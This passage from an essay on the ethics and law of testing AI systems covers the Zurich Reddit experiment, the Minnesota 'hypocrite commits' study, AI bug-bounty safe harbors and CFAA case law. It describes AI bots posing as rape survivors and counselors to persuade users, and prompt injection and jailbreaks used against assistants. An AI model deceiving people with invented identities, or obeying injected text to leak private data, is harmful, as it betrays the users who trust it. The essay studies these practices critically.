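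Many of the accounts invented a life story. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at fifteen. Others posed as a trauma counselor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the archive and checked a sample of the identity labels by hand. They found that 43% of the comments claimed some personal, professional or social identity.

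The team also lied about consent in the instructions it gave its software for profiling users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprinted the instructions, which stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though they had done neither.

According to the draft, personalized AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The team left out posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who lost an argument were more or less likely to delete their posts, the rates are biased. A delta also shows only that someone conceded a point that day, so we can't tell whether they still agreed a month later.

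The most intrusive part of the experiment, profiling people by ethnicity and politics without asking them, added the least. Comments personalized this way did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with a margin of error of roughly eight points if the three groups were about the same size. The team therefore could not show that profiling made the AI more persuasive.

### What the ethics review did

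The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to Swissinfo, a researcher then employed at the university submitted it in April 2024 as one of four projects, the only one with AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team ignored at least the part about the platform's rules.

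*META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team's post to the forum, also reports that after the review the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorized to personalized ones, without consulting it again. The committee therefore never assessed the plan they carried out.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. They admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologized, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to advise against publication, apologize publicly, review how the study had been approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter. But the university opposed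 suppressing the paper, arguing that the project gave "important insights" and the risks were minimal.

On April 26, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish and issued a fuller apology. The university soon changed its position, pointing out that the lead researcher had left in September, before the study began, and placing the responsibility on the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The team had asked to stay anonymous, which made it even harder to hold anyone accountable.

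### Whether consent would have spoiled the test

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They had a point, because people read a comment differently when they know a machine wrote it, and paid survey volunteers aren't much like people arguing for fun.

A later experiment confirms that the setting matters, but also shows how much a researcher can hide from people who have agreed to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 volunteers to different versions of it. Everyone used the ordinary version for four weeks. Then, for eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The volunteers had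 consented at the start, and the researchers had told them that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on which topic or when.

The secret persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The Zurich team was therefore right that a short, arranged conversation is a poor guide to ordinary use, but wrong to assume that the only alternative was to experiment on people without their consent.

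The two studies aren't equivalent. Velez and colleagues concede that their volunteers knew they were in a study, which may have put them on guard, and a chatbot that mentions basic income is very different from a stranger who claims to have survived rape. Nobody has shown that volunteers on a purpose-built forum would react to such a story exactly as r/changemyview users did. But this gap is much narrower than the one the r/changemyview researchers claimed to be filling, and they would have needed to explain why filling it justified experimenting on people without their consent.

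Other studies have deceived consenting people about more sensitive matters. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), volunteers talked to an AI that had a hidden incentive to influence them. The researchers avoided topics involving serious harm and revealed the incentive at the end. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The participants' belief increased, and a correction afterwards reversed the effect. The Zurich team could not have given such a correction to everyone who read its comments, because it did not know who they were.

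The moderators were also willing to help with research. They told Retraction Watch that they had taken part in many studies, though they would have refused this one (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A reader who commented on the article drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's writing on secrecy to propose a way around the problem of advance warning. Just as citizens can approve of secret war plans in general without seeing any particular plan, researchers could ask a forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research at an unspecified time. The reader suspected that most members would say no, but thought researchers should ask anyway.

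### Whether society needed to know

The second defense was that AI persuasion is dangerous enough that society needs real-world evidence about it. The danger is real, and according to the draft, no one had done a large field experiment before. The moderators replied that the experiment revealed nothing new, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without posting to anyone. Their claim goes a little too far, because a downloaded copy can't show how a poster would respond to a new comment.

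A better reply is that the method destroyed most of the benefit. The team withdrew its findings, leaving the public with an anonymous draft and a scandal. The harm fell on people who had no say in the matter. Sarah Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, wrote in a post quoted by Retraction Watch that the forum depends on members trusting that they aren't debating bots. The university's claim of minimal risk is also hard to support. The researchers read every comment before posting it, but afterwards they measured only deltas and didn't check whether the comments had distressed anyone.

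Some people have defended the experiment by saying that Reddit is full of bots anyway, but this fails as an ethical defense for the same reason as the tester's similar argument about everyday scam emails. If they are right about the bots, the study also has a scientific problem, since some of the users the AI persuaded may have been bots themselves.

US rules did not apply to the Swiss team, but a board using the four conditions would have had trouble finding that the study met the first three. Having a fake survivor reply to people who post about sexual violence poses more than an everyday risk. The profiling affected people's privacy. The researchers could also have studied covert persuasion with volunteers. They partly met the fourth condition by eventually telling the moderators.

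### The "hypocrite commits" study

An earlier case involved far fewer people and no AI. Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on, depends on outsiders who send in patches, or corrections to its code. Maintainers, many of whom know the senders only by email address, read each patch and decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could use this process to plant security holes.

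In August 2020, the researchers sent maintainers patches that seemed to fix a small problem but introduced a worse one. They called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change to the code). According to an LWN report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two accounts under false names, and one of the patches was an ordinary bug fix. Their paper appeared in February 2021.

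The trouble started in April with patches from another Minnesota project, which was meant to find bugs automatically. The patches annoyed Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable releases of Linux. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* recounts how he lost patience and banned the whole university from contributing. Developers began removing the university's earlier patches. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board soon concluded that the project had sent the recent patches in good faith, but by then maintainers had no easy way to tell an honest mistake from an experiment.

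The university halted the research. The foundation demanded that the researchers fully account for the flawed patches and withdraw the paper, and they complied and apologized. The advisory board then reviewed all the researchers' earlier contributions, which took still more of volunteers' and staff's time. On May 9, in the *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota department confirmed the board's findings and apologized again for an "inappropriately designed" project.

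*How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), a forum post from the time, reports that both the researchers and the university's review board had apparently concluded that the study did not involve human subjects. That conclusion had some basis, because the researchers were interested in a process for checking code. Their letter of apology, quoted by It's FOSS, described their aim as finding problems with "the patching process". But that process consists of people reading email. The researchers wrote to particular maintainers under false names and recorded whether they noticed the flaw. That looks a lot like obtaining data through interaction, and a maintainer who approved a dangerous patch might have felt that the data were about him.

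The wider question from *The Menlo Report* can be answered without settling this argument. The study took up the maintainers' working hours and put their reputations at risk. It could have harmed anyone who ran Linux if a flawed patch had slipped through. It also harmed Minnesota colleagues who had nothing to do with it but were banned. A list of stakeholders would have included all three groups, however the board defined a human subject.

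Here, too, the researchers argued that asking would have spoiled the test, because maintainers who expected a bad patch would look harder. That is true if they expect one this week, but the researchers could have agreed with the project's leaders on a period of several months and a small number of patches, and given one senior person a list of the patches so that no flawed code could be released. The leaders could then have asked maintainers whether they would accept unannounced tests. A maintainer who handles a thousand patches a year and knows that up to five might be tests can hardly check every patch more closely.

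The other defense was that the public needed to know about a weakness in software that it depends on. Planted code is a serious danger, and this defense is somewhat stronger than the Zurich team's because the test dealt directly with the people who could fix the weakness. That also left less excuse for testing them without telling them. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* includes among its remedies a guide to good practice, which the advisory board planned to write with researchers. Open-source maintainers have since had to deal with AI agents under evaluation, again without being asked.

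### Whom to ask, whom to tell later and whom to leave out

A demonstrator has to ask for consent from anyone the test singles out or exposes to more than everyday risk. In the email test, this includes every customer whose assistant the tester attacks. She also has to ask whoever is responsible for the community where the test takes place, such as a forum's moderators or a software project's leaders. They know what their members have agreed to and can stop a test that goes wrong. She needs their permission in addition to the members' consent, because moderators can't consent on behalf of four million people. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may have to include consulting the community, since individual consent does not cover harm to a group.

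The tester may give some people the details only afterwards. Volunteers can agree to a study without knowing its exact purpose, as long as they know they are in one and get a full explanation at the end. Maintainers who have accepted unannounced tests don't need to know the date. The tester may also inform bystanders later, or through a service provider, if asking them first is impracticable, their risk is minimal, and someone independent has agreed that it is. Often the tester can avoid involving bystanders by changing the test. For example, volunteers can use new inboxes filled with invented letters, so the test doesn't involve real messages from their friends and family.

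A researcher may not use people who have already refused. A forum that bans undisclosed bots has refused on behalf of its members, and a researcher who disagrees can try to persuade the moderators or start her own forum. She also may not use children, people in crisis or anyone else who can't freely decide, unless the study is for their benefit and someone who truly represents them has agreed. And she may not deceive people she could never find again, because she would have no way to correct what she had told them.

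## Getting permission from the system's owner

Even if every volunteer in the email test has signed a form, the tester still needs permission from the company whose system she plans to attack. She can negotiate a contract that names the accounts, methods and dates, or rely on a safe harbor the company has published for anyone testing its products. A contract is safer because she can ask about anything unclear before she signs. A published safe harbor suits a tester the company doesn't know, but she has to read it closely because it may cover much less than she plans to do.

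### Reading a safe harbor clause by clause

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and offers its customers two standard safe harbors. It launched the Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional software (HackerOne, 2022) and added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026, arguing that legal ambiguity was slowing responsible AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Customers can adopt either or both.

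A tester should first check what conduct the company authorizes. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", as long as testers use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. That includes testing whether an email assistant leaks a tax return, but probably not whether an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, because no one has broken into anything. HackerOne wrote an AI version of the statement for cases like the second, and according to its guide for customers, this version extends to unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards.

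A company that adopts a safe harbor gets a badge on its program page, but according to the guide, adoption "does not change the program scopes", which define the systems covered. Suppose the email assistant's vendor displays the AI badge but lists only its website and billing system as open to testing. Attacking the assistant would still be outside the program, and a tester who looked only at the badge would have no protection.

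The two sides may also disagree about who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone, but to try to agree with the tester and, if that fails, look to best practices and standards. However, that advice isn't in the promise itself, and HackerOne doesn't say who could settle a dispute. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, reserves "the sole right" to determine whether a tester broke its rules accidentally or in good faith. This approach has some merit because GitHub knows its own systems and gives a tester considerable credit for asking beforehand, but a company that a tester has just embarrassed is a poor judge of her motives.

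Terms of service often forbid what a tester needs to do, so a useful safe harbor waives those restrictions. Under the Gold Standard, the company waives any restriction that conflicts with good-faith research and agrees not to sue a tester for bypassing technical protections on the applications in scope. GitHub waives its restrictions only for research under its bounty program. It also promises not to bring claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted work.

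IBM (2025) waives conflicting terms too, but is stricter about methods. Testers may go no further than a proof of concept and must stop as soon as they come across sensitive data. IBM doesn't authorize phishing, so someone who wanted to show that AI-written scams work on its staff would need a separate agreement.

A company can also withdraw protection from future tests by closing its program, because the Gold Standard applies "while this program is active". Under HackerOne's guide, the company cannot withdraw it from tests that people have already done in good faith. A company can switch on the AI safe harbor by itself but needs HackerOne's staff to switch it off, which makes a sudden withdrawal a little less likely. A careful tester still saves a dated copy of the policy and scope on the day she starts.

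The last clause concerns lawsuits by others. Under the Gold Standard, the company promises to make it known that the tester did good-faith research. This could help her in court, but it won't pay for a lawyer, and GitHub explicitly refuses to defend or indemnify anyone. GitHub may protect her more through how it handles reports that affect another company. It passes on the details only after that company has promised in writing not to sue her or contact the police. It also withholds her name unless she consents in writing, though it warns that a court could order it to hand over information.

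### What AI developers offered in 2024

When Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for AI research in 2024, they examined the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several developers had bug bounties and safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Someone who got a model to produce hate speech or abusive images was usually breaking the developer's terms, whatever the reason. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

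Account suspensions were a more immediate worry than lawsuits. The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its images copied existing work. It gave no warning or reason, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for suspensions, and the team found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

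They proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorized, waive the terms that forbid it, and promise not to sue. This resembles HackerOne's wording, but it covers any behavior the developer's usage policy prohibits, and the developer would not be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and restore any it suspended by mistake.

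In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope and follow coordinated disclosure, usually waiting 90 days before publishing. They would not be allowed to disrupt the service or deliberately access other people's data. If they came across such data, they would have to stop, report it at once, and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't gain the protection just by calling themselves researchers, because it depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. This argument works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a developer who sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon can't wait for a court. The team therefore suggests that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance. Developers unwilling to share that decision could instead run a transparent appeals process, though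 some researchers would be locked out while they wait.

Their account of how researchers suffer rests partly on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it omits people who never started because they feared the consequences. Their reading of the policies is easier to check. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by six of the team, repeated the main finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

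### Where the developers stand in late 2026

Developers now invite outsiders to report more kinds of AI flaws, but they still tend to distinguish an AI system that does something harmful from one that only produces harmful text.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepts flaws even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. The email assistant's flaw resembles the program's first example, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it leak private information. To qualify, the attack must succeed at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems, at its own discretion.

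The 50% rule helps engineers, who need to reproduce a problem before they can fix it, but it excludes some dangerous flaws. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, a criminal who sends the same person ten emails has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accepts some reports outside its listed categories case by case, so a tester with a less reliable attack could still ask OpenAI to consider it.

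OpenAI's public bounty program excludes jailbreaks. The company instead runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. For a version of the biology bounty that covered GPT-5.6, OpenAI required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This process gives researchers clear permission, but that permission may be useless to someone who wants to warn the public, because the agreement can limit what they publish.

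Anthropic takes a similar approach with less explicit protection. Its bounty policy, posted in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but researchers can report them to a separate email address. Anthropic has also paid invited researchers to attack its safeguards. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program that asked them to test unreleased defenses for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many topics.

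Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its policy, but keeps "final and sole discretion" over what counts. The policy doesn't waive the terms of service or promise to support researchers if someone else sues them. The May version carried neither of HackerOne's safe harbor marks, although the older reporting program that Anthropic had just closed (Anthropic, 2026) was under the Gold Standard. If the policy changes, the old terms continue to apply only to flaws that researchers have already reported, so someone who has tested a system but not yet reported a flaw might lose their protection.

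Google launched a dedicated reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, offering up to $20,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues because Google doesn't consider rewards the right way to deal with them, though it still encourages people to report them. xAI likewise has people email reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection to its safety team and reserves its HackerOne bounty for product security.

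Developers have practical reasons to leave jailbreaks out of their bug bounties. Jailbreaks are common, many produce nothing worse than rude language, and engineers often can't fix them one at a time. A developer who won't pay for jailbreaks hasn't necessarily forbidden researchers to look for them. A researcher who finds one can still report it, but she has no clear promise about what will happen to her account. HackerOne's AI safe harbor could fill this gap if developers adopted it and listed their models as in scope.

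The other route is an invitation from the developer. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, whom the company selects and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Their permission is unlikely to be in doubt. But OpenAI decides who takes part and what they work on, so the network is little help to someone investigating a danger the company would rather ignore.

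The European Union has tried to give outside evaluators firmer protection. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing their most advanced models or publishing the results, whether through legal action or technical measures such as suspending accounts. The evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse people's data or use their findings to make threats.

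OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The promise covers evaluators who get access from a developer under the code, so a hobbyist with an ordinary account can't count on it. Anyone testing a Meta or Microsoft product without such access has to rely on that company's own terms.

### What an owner cannot authorize

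Each of these promises comes from a single organization, which can give up only its own claims. HackerOne's AI safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and HackerOne's Gold Standard text warns that third parties aren't bound by it. This limit matters for AI products because they often depend on several companies. If the email assistant's vendor rents its language model from one company and its customers get their mail from another, the vendor's permission doesn't waive either company's claims.

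| Who could object | What the vendor's safe harbor does | What the tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Gives up its own claims if she keeps to the conditions | Nothing more |
| The company that supplies the AI model | Nothing | That company's authorization, if the test breaks its terms |
| A customer's mail provider | Nothing | The provider's authorization, or test accounts on the vendor's own servers |
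| The customer | Nothing | Her consent |
| People who have written to the customer | Nothing | Their consent, or an inbox full of invented letters |
| A prosecutor | Helps show that the vendor allowed the access | A test that breaks no other law |

OpenAI's safety bounty lets researchers test the risks of connecting its products to outside tools, but they must obey the terms of service of whoever runs those tools. A researcher who attacked a stranger's calendar through ChatGPT could find a flaw that OpenAI wants to hear about, but would still have no right to access the calendar.

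A company can't stop the state from bringing charges, and Longpre and colleagues point out that their proposed legal safe harbor would protect researchers only from civil claims. But the owner's permission can remove an essential part of the crime of accessing a computer without authorization. It doesn't do this for crimes that don't depend on the owner's wishes, so a developer can't authorize a tester to generate sexual images of children or to defraud a pensioner with its chatbot. The US Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

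The vendor can avoid most of these limits by giving the tester dummy accounts instead of access to its customers, because it has full authority over its own accounts.

### Permission after the fact

A company might approve of a test only after it has happened. Suppose someone breaks into the email assistant, copies a customer's mail and tells the vendor. The vendor thanks them, pays a bounty and announces that a researcher helped improve its security. Uber tried something like this, and a US court considered whether the later approval made the break-in legal.

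*USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account in October 2016. They found digital keys in the code stored there, used them to enter Uber's data store, and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified in that investigation.

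Sullivan and his colleagues tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty and did not mention that they had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data. No one at Uber told the Commission, and the breach stayed secret for about a year, until a new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. One of the hackers pleaded guilty to computer crime. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony.

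On appeal, Sullivan argued that there was no felony to conceal because Uber had authorized the hackers' access through the agreement. *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) based this on the claim that the law lets computer owners decide "when and on what terms" to authorize access. But forgiving intruders doesn't mean they had permission to enter, just as a homeowner who forgives a burglar hasn't invited him in. The argument still has some appeal, because the computers were Uber's and Uber was willing to forgive the hackers.

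The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. The law makes it a crime when someone "accesses" a computer "without authorization", so McKeown concluded that a person must have permission at the moment of access, which the hackers lacked. Otherwise, she added, criminals could steal data, demand a ransom, and insist that the victim rewrite its bounty rules to make the theft legal. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), leaving the ruling in place.

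*How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA* (Dinzeo, 2025) reported a warning from the Security Innovation Network, an industry group, that the decision could discourage companies and ethical hackers from disclosing flaws. The concern is reasonable for an honest tester who strays slightly outside a program's scope, finds something serious and wants to report it at once. The company can no longer make her access lawful by approving it later, so she may keep quiet. But Uber's hackers are a poor example of such a tester, since they took 600,000 people's data and received $100,000 for their silence.

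The ruling also protects testers. If a company could grant permission retroactively, it could presumably also revoke it retroactively, and a researcher who had followed every rule could become a criminal. McKeown gave this as another reason to judge authorization as of the time of access. A tester who has saved the policy in force when she began is therefore in a stronger position if the company later changes its mind.

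Anyone judging a demonstration should check whether the permission came before the first access and whether the company knew what it was approving. A later thank-you note or bounty shows that the company valued the report, or perhaps wanted to avoid a scandal. In Uber's case, the 600,000 people whose details the hackers downloaded had no part in the agreement.

The court did not decide whether a bug bounty can authorize access in advance, because nobody claimed that Uber's had done so. That question remains open for every tester who relies on a published policy. A company that publishes a safe harbor can reasonably expect to be held to it, but a tester planning something risky would do better to get a signed agreement that names her, the systems and the dates.

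## Testing without the owner's permission

Some testers don't ask the owner for permission, usually because they expect a refusal or because an owner who knew about the test would behave better during it. Without a contract or a safe harbor, they have to work out what the law allows. In the US that mainly means the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which a jury convicted Morris. Congress wrote it to address computer break-ins, and lawyers still disagree about how it applies to using prompts to make a chatbot misbehave.

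### What the CFAA forbids

The access provision is one of the two parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that matter most to someone testing an AI system. Under it, people commit a crime if they deliberately get into a computer "without authorization", or go beyond the access they have, and obtain information from a "protected computer" that way. Courts treat effectively every internet-connected computer as protected, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), a study of how the Act applies to prompt injection.

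The damage provision covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, command or information to a computer and intentionally damages it that way, even without breaking in. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. One appeals court let an employer sue a union under this provision because the union's mass emails had disrupted the employer's network.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exemption for research. A good motive doesn't protect a tester who lacks permission, because the access provision only requires that she meant to get in. Companies that lose at least $5,000 can also sue under the Act, so a tester can end up in court even if no prosecutor pursues the case.

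### Van Buren and the gates

For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorized access. On the broadest view, breaking a website's rules while logged in was a federal crime, even if the violation was only lying about one's height on a dating site.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had a valid login to a license-plate database that his department let him use only for police work. He ran a search in exchange for money, and his customer was part of an FBI sting. The court overturned his conviction six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the court held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off-limits to them. Van Buren's login let him into the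 database, so he didn't violate the Act by using it for an improper reason.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains the Supreme Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either has permission to enter a system, or a part of it, or does not. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* quotes the majority's warning that if every breach of a computer-use policy is a crime, then "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals."

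But the court didn't say what counts as a gate. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) that the footnote made no sense, since the court had just freed a man whom only a policy had restrained. The footnote can be reconciled with the ruling, because the policy limited Van Buren's reasons for using the database. The court may have wanted to leave open whether a written rule against opening a folder at all counts as a gate when the folder has no lock.

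A tester who carries on after receiving a cease-and-desist letter can't safely assume that her working login protects her. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit treated such a letter as withdrawing permission when it decided Facebook's suit against a company called Power Ventures. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, a later essay for the American Constitution Society, argues that if the Act gives legal force to passwords, it should give the same force to cease-and-desist letters.

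### Researchers with false accounts

A year before *Van Buren*, a lower court considered how the Act applies to people who break a website's rules to study it. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring sites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fake job seekers, post fake jobs and compare the rankings. The sites' terms banned false information, so in 2016 the two researchers and several others sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech.

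In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the government argued that nobody was likely to prosecute the researchers. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution was not "impossible", and the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make the researchers depend on prosecutors' goodwill. The court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The planned research therefore did not violate the Act, and the court dismissed the suit as moot.

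The researchers won, but the precedent is limited. The court did not decide the First Amendment question, so it did not establish a constitutional right to do such research. The decision also doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as ZwillGen (2020) notes, and website owners can still sue people who break their terms. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit thought that hiQ, a company that had collected public profiles from LinkedIn, had probably not violated the CFAA, but later that year a judge found that it had broken its contract with LinkedIn.

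For their test, Wilson and Mislove planned to state on every fake profile and job posting that it was not real, so that genuine applicants would not waste time on it. In 2016 that label probably had no effect on a ranking algorithm. It might well affect the results on a site that now ranks candidates with a language model, so anyone repeating the study would need another way to protect real applicants.

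### The AT&T email addresses

A harder case involves information that an owner has left unguarded by mistake. In 2010, AT&T's website gave an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the iPad's serial number, because the site was set up to fill in the owner's login page automatically. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that tried one number after another, and with help from Andrew Auernheimer he collected about 114,000 addresses. Auernheimer gave the list to the website Gawker, which published a story about the flaw.

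A federal jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In April 2014 the Third Circuit vacated the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Auernheimer, his collaborator and AT&T's servers had all been outside New Jersey at the time. The court noted in a footnote that the trial had produced no evidence of the program getting past a password or similar barrier. But it did not decide whether collecting the email addresses was unauthorized access, so the case left that question open for anyone who finds, say, that changing a number in a web address reveals other people's chatbot conversations.

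*Van Buren* would probably help Auernheimer today, since almost nothing blocked access to the data, but his conduct still wouldn't be a good model. He and Spitler took 114,000 addresses when a handful would have proved the flaw. Prosecutors also produced chat logs in which the two discussed ways to profit from the data.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Courts have narrowed the Act slowly, one case at a time. In May 2022 the Department of Justice moved faster by telling federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. HackerOne's standard safe harbor later used nearly the same definition of such research, which has three requirements:

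- The person accesses the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability.
- They do it in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- They use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices, machines or online services, or its users, safer.

The department says that someone who looks for security holes in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research. It also told prosecutors that some common violations of terms of service, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, are not enough by themselves for a charge. Wilson and Mislove planned to do almost exactly that. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

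The Justice Department's CFAA charging policy controls only what federal prosecutors do. State prosecutors can still bring cases under their own computer crime laws, and California's closely resembles the CFAA. Companies can also still sue under the CFAA itself. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns that researchers can't treat the policy as a firm assurance, because it doesn't affect civil liability. Albert and colleagues point out that the department can also change the policy at any time.

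The definition fits some AI tests badly. A hiring model that marks down older applicants is flawed in the broad sense used for AI, but it may not have a "security flaw or vulnerability" the way an assistant that leaks a tax return does. A demonstrator who sends an AI-written scam to strangers would fail the second requirement, because the exercise is meant to fool people.

### Whether prompting a model counts as hacking

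Suppose a tester logs in to a chatbot with her own account and, after a few refusals, gets it to explain how to build a bomb. She has permission to use the chatbot, but not for that purpose. Has she accessed anything without authorization?

Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a user goes through a closed gate by knowingly getting around the code that developers write to determine which content their system may produce. He compares this with SQL injection, a database attack that lawyers generally regard as illegal. He thinks it makes no difference that the model composes its answer on the spot instead of fetching it from a file, because the user still obtains information from a protected computer.

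Albert and colleagues think the law could go either way, because *Van Buren* supports two readings. In some passages the court writes about entering an off-limits area of the computer. On that reading, a person who types into the chat box hasn't entered an off-limits area. She is like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone in the house into telling her a secret, which is wrong but isn't breaking in. Elsewhere the court writes about *obtaining* information from off-limits areas, and on that reading getting the secret through the door might be enough to break the law. The court's examples of areas were files, folders and databases, so it is also unclear whether a judge would treat a language model's chat box, the developer's hidden instructions and the model itself as three areas or one.

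Kilovaty's comparison is weaker than it looks because, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained, a language model lacks the division between commands and data that SQL injection crosses. When a model refuses a request, it has predicted that a refusal should come next, and rewording the request can lead to a different prediction. Getting past a refusal is therefore more like changing the model's output than breaking through a barrier. Kilovaty partly anticipates this objection, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump" and conceding that it is hard to apply to AI. His argument is stronger where a separate filter screens the model's inputs and outputs, because such a filter is at least a distinct piece of code written to block things.

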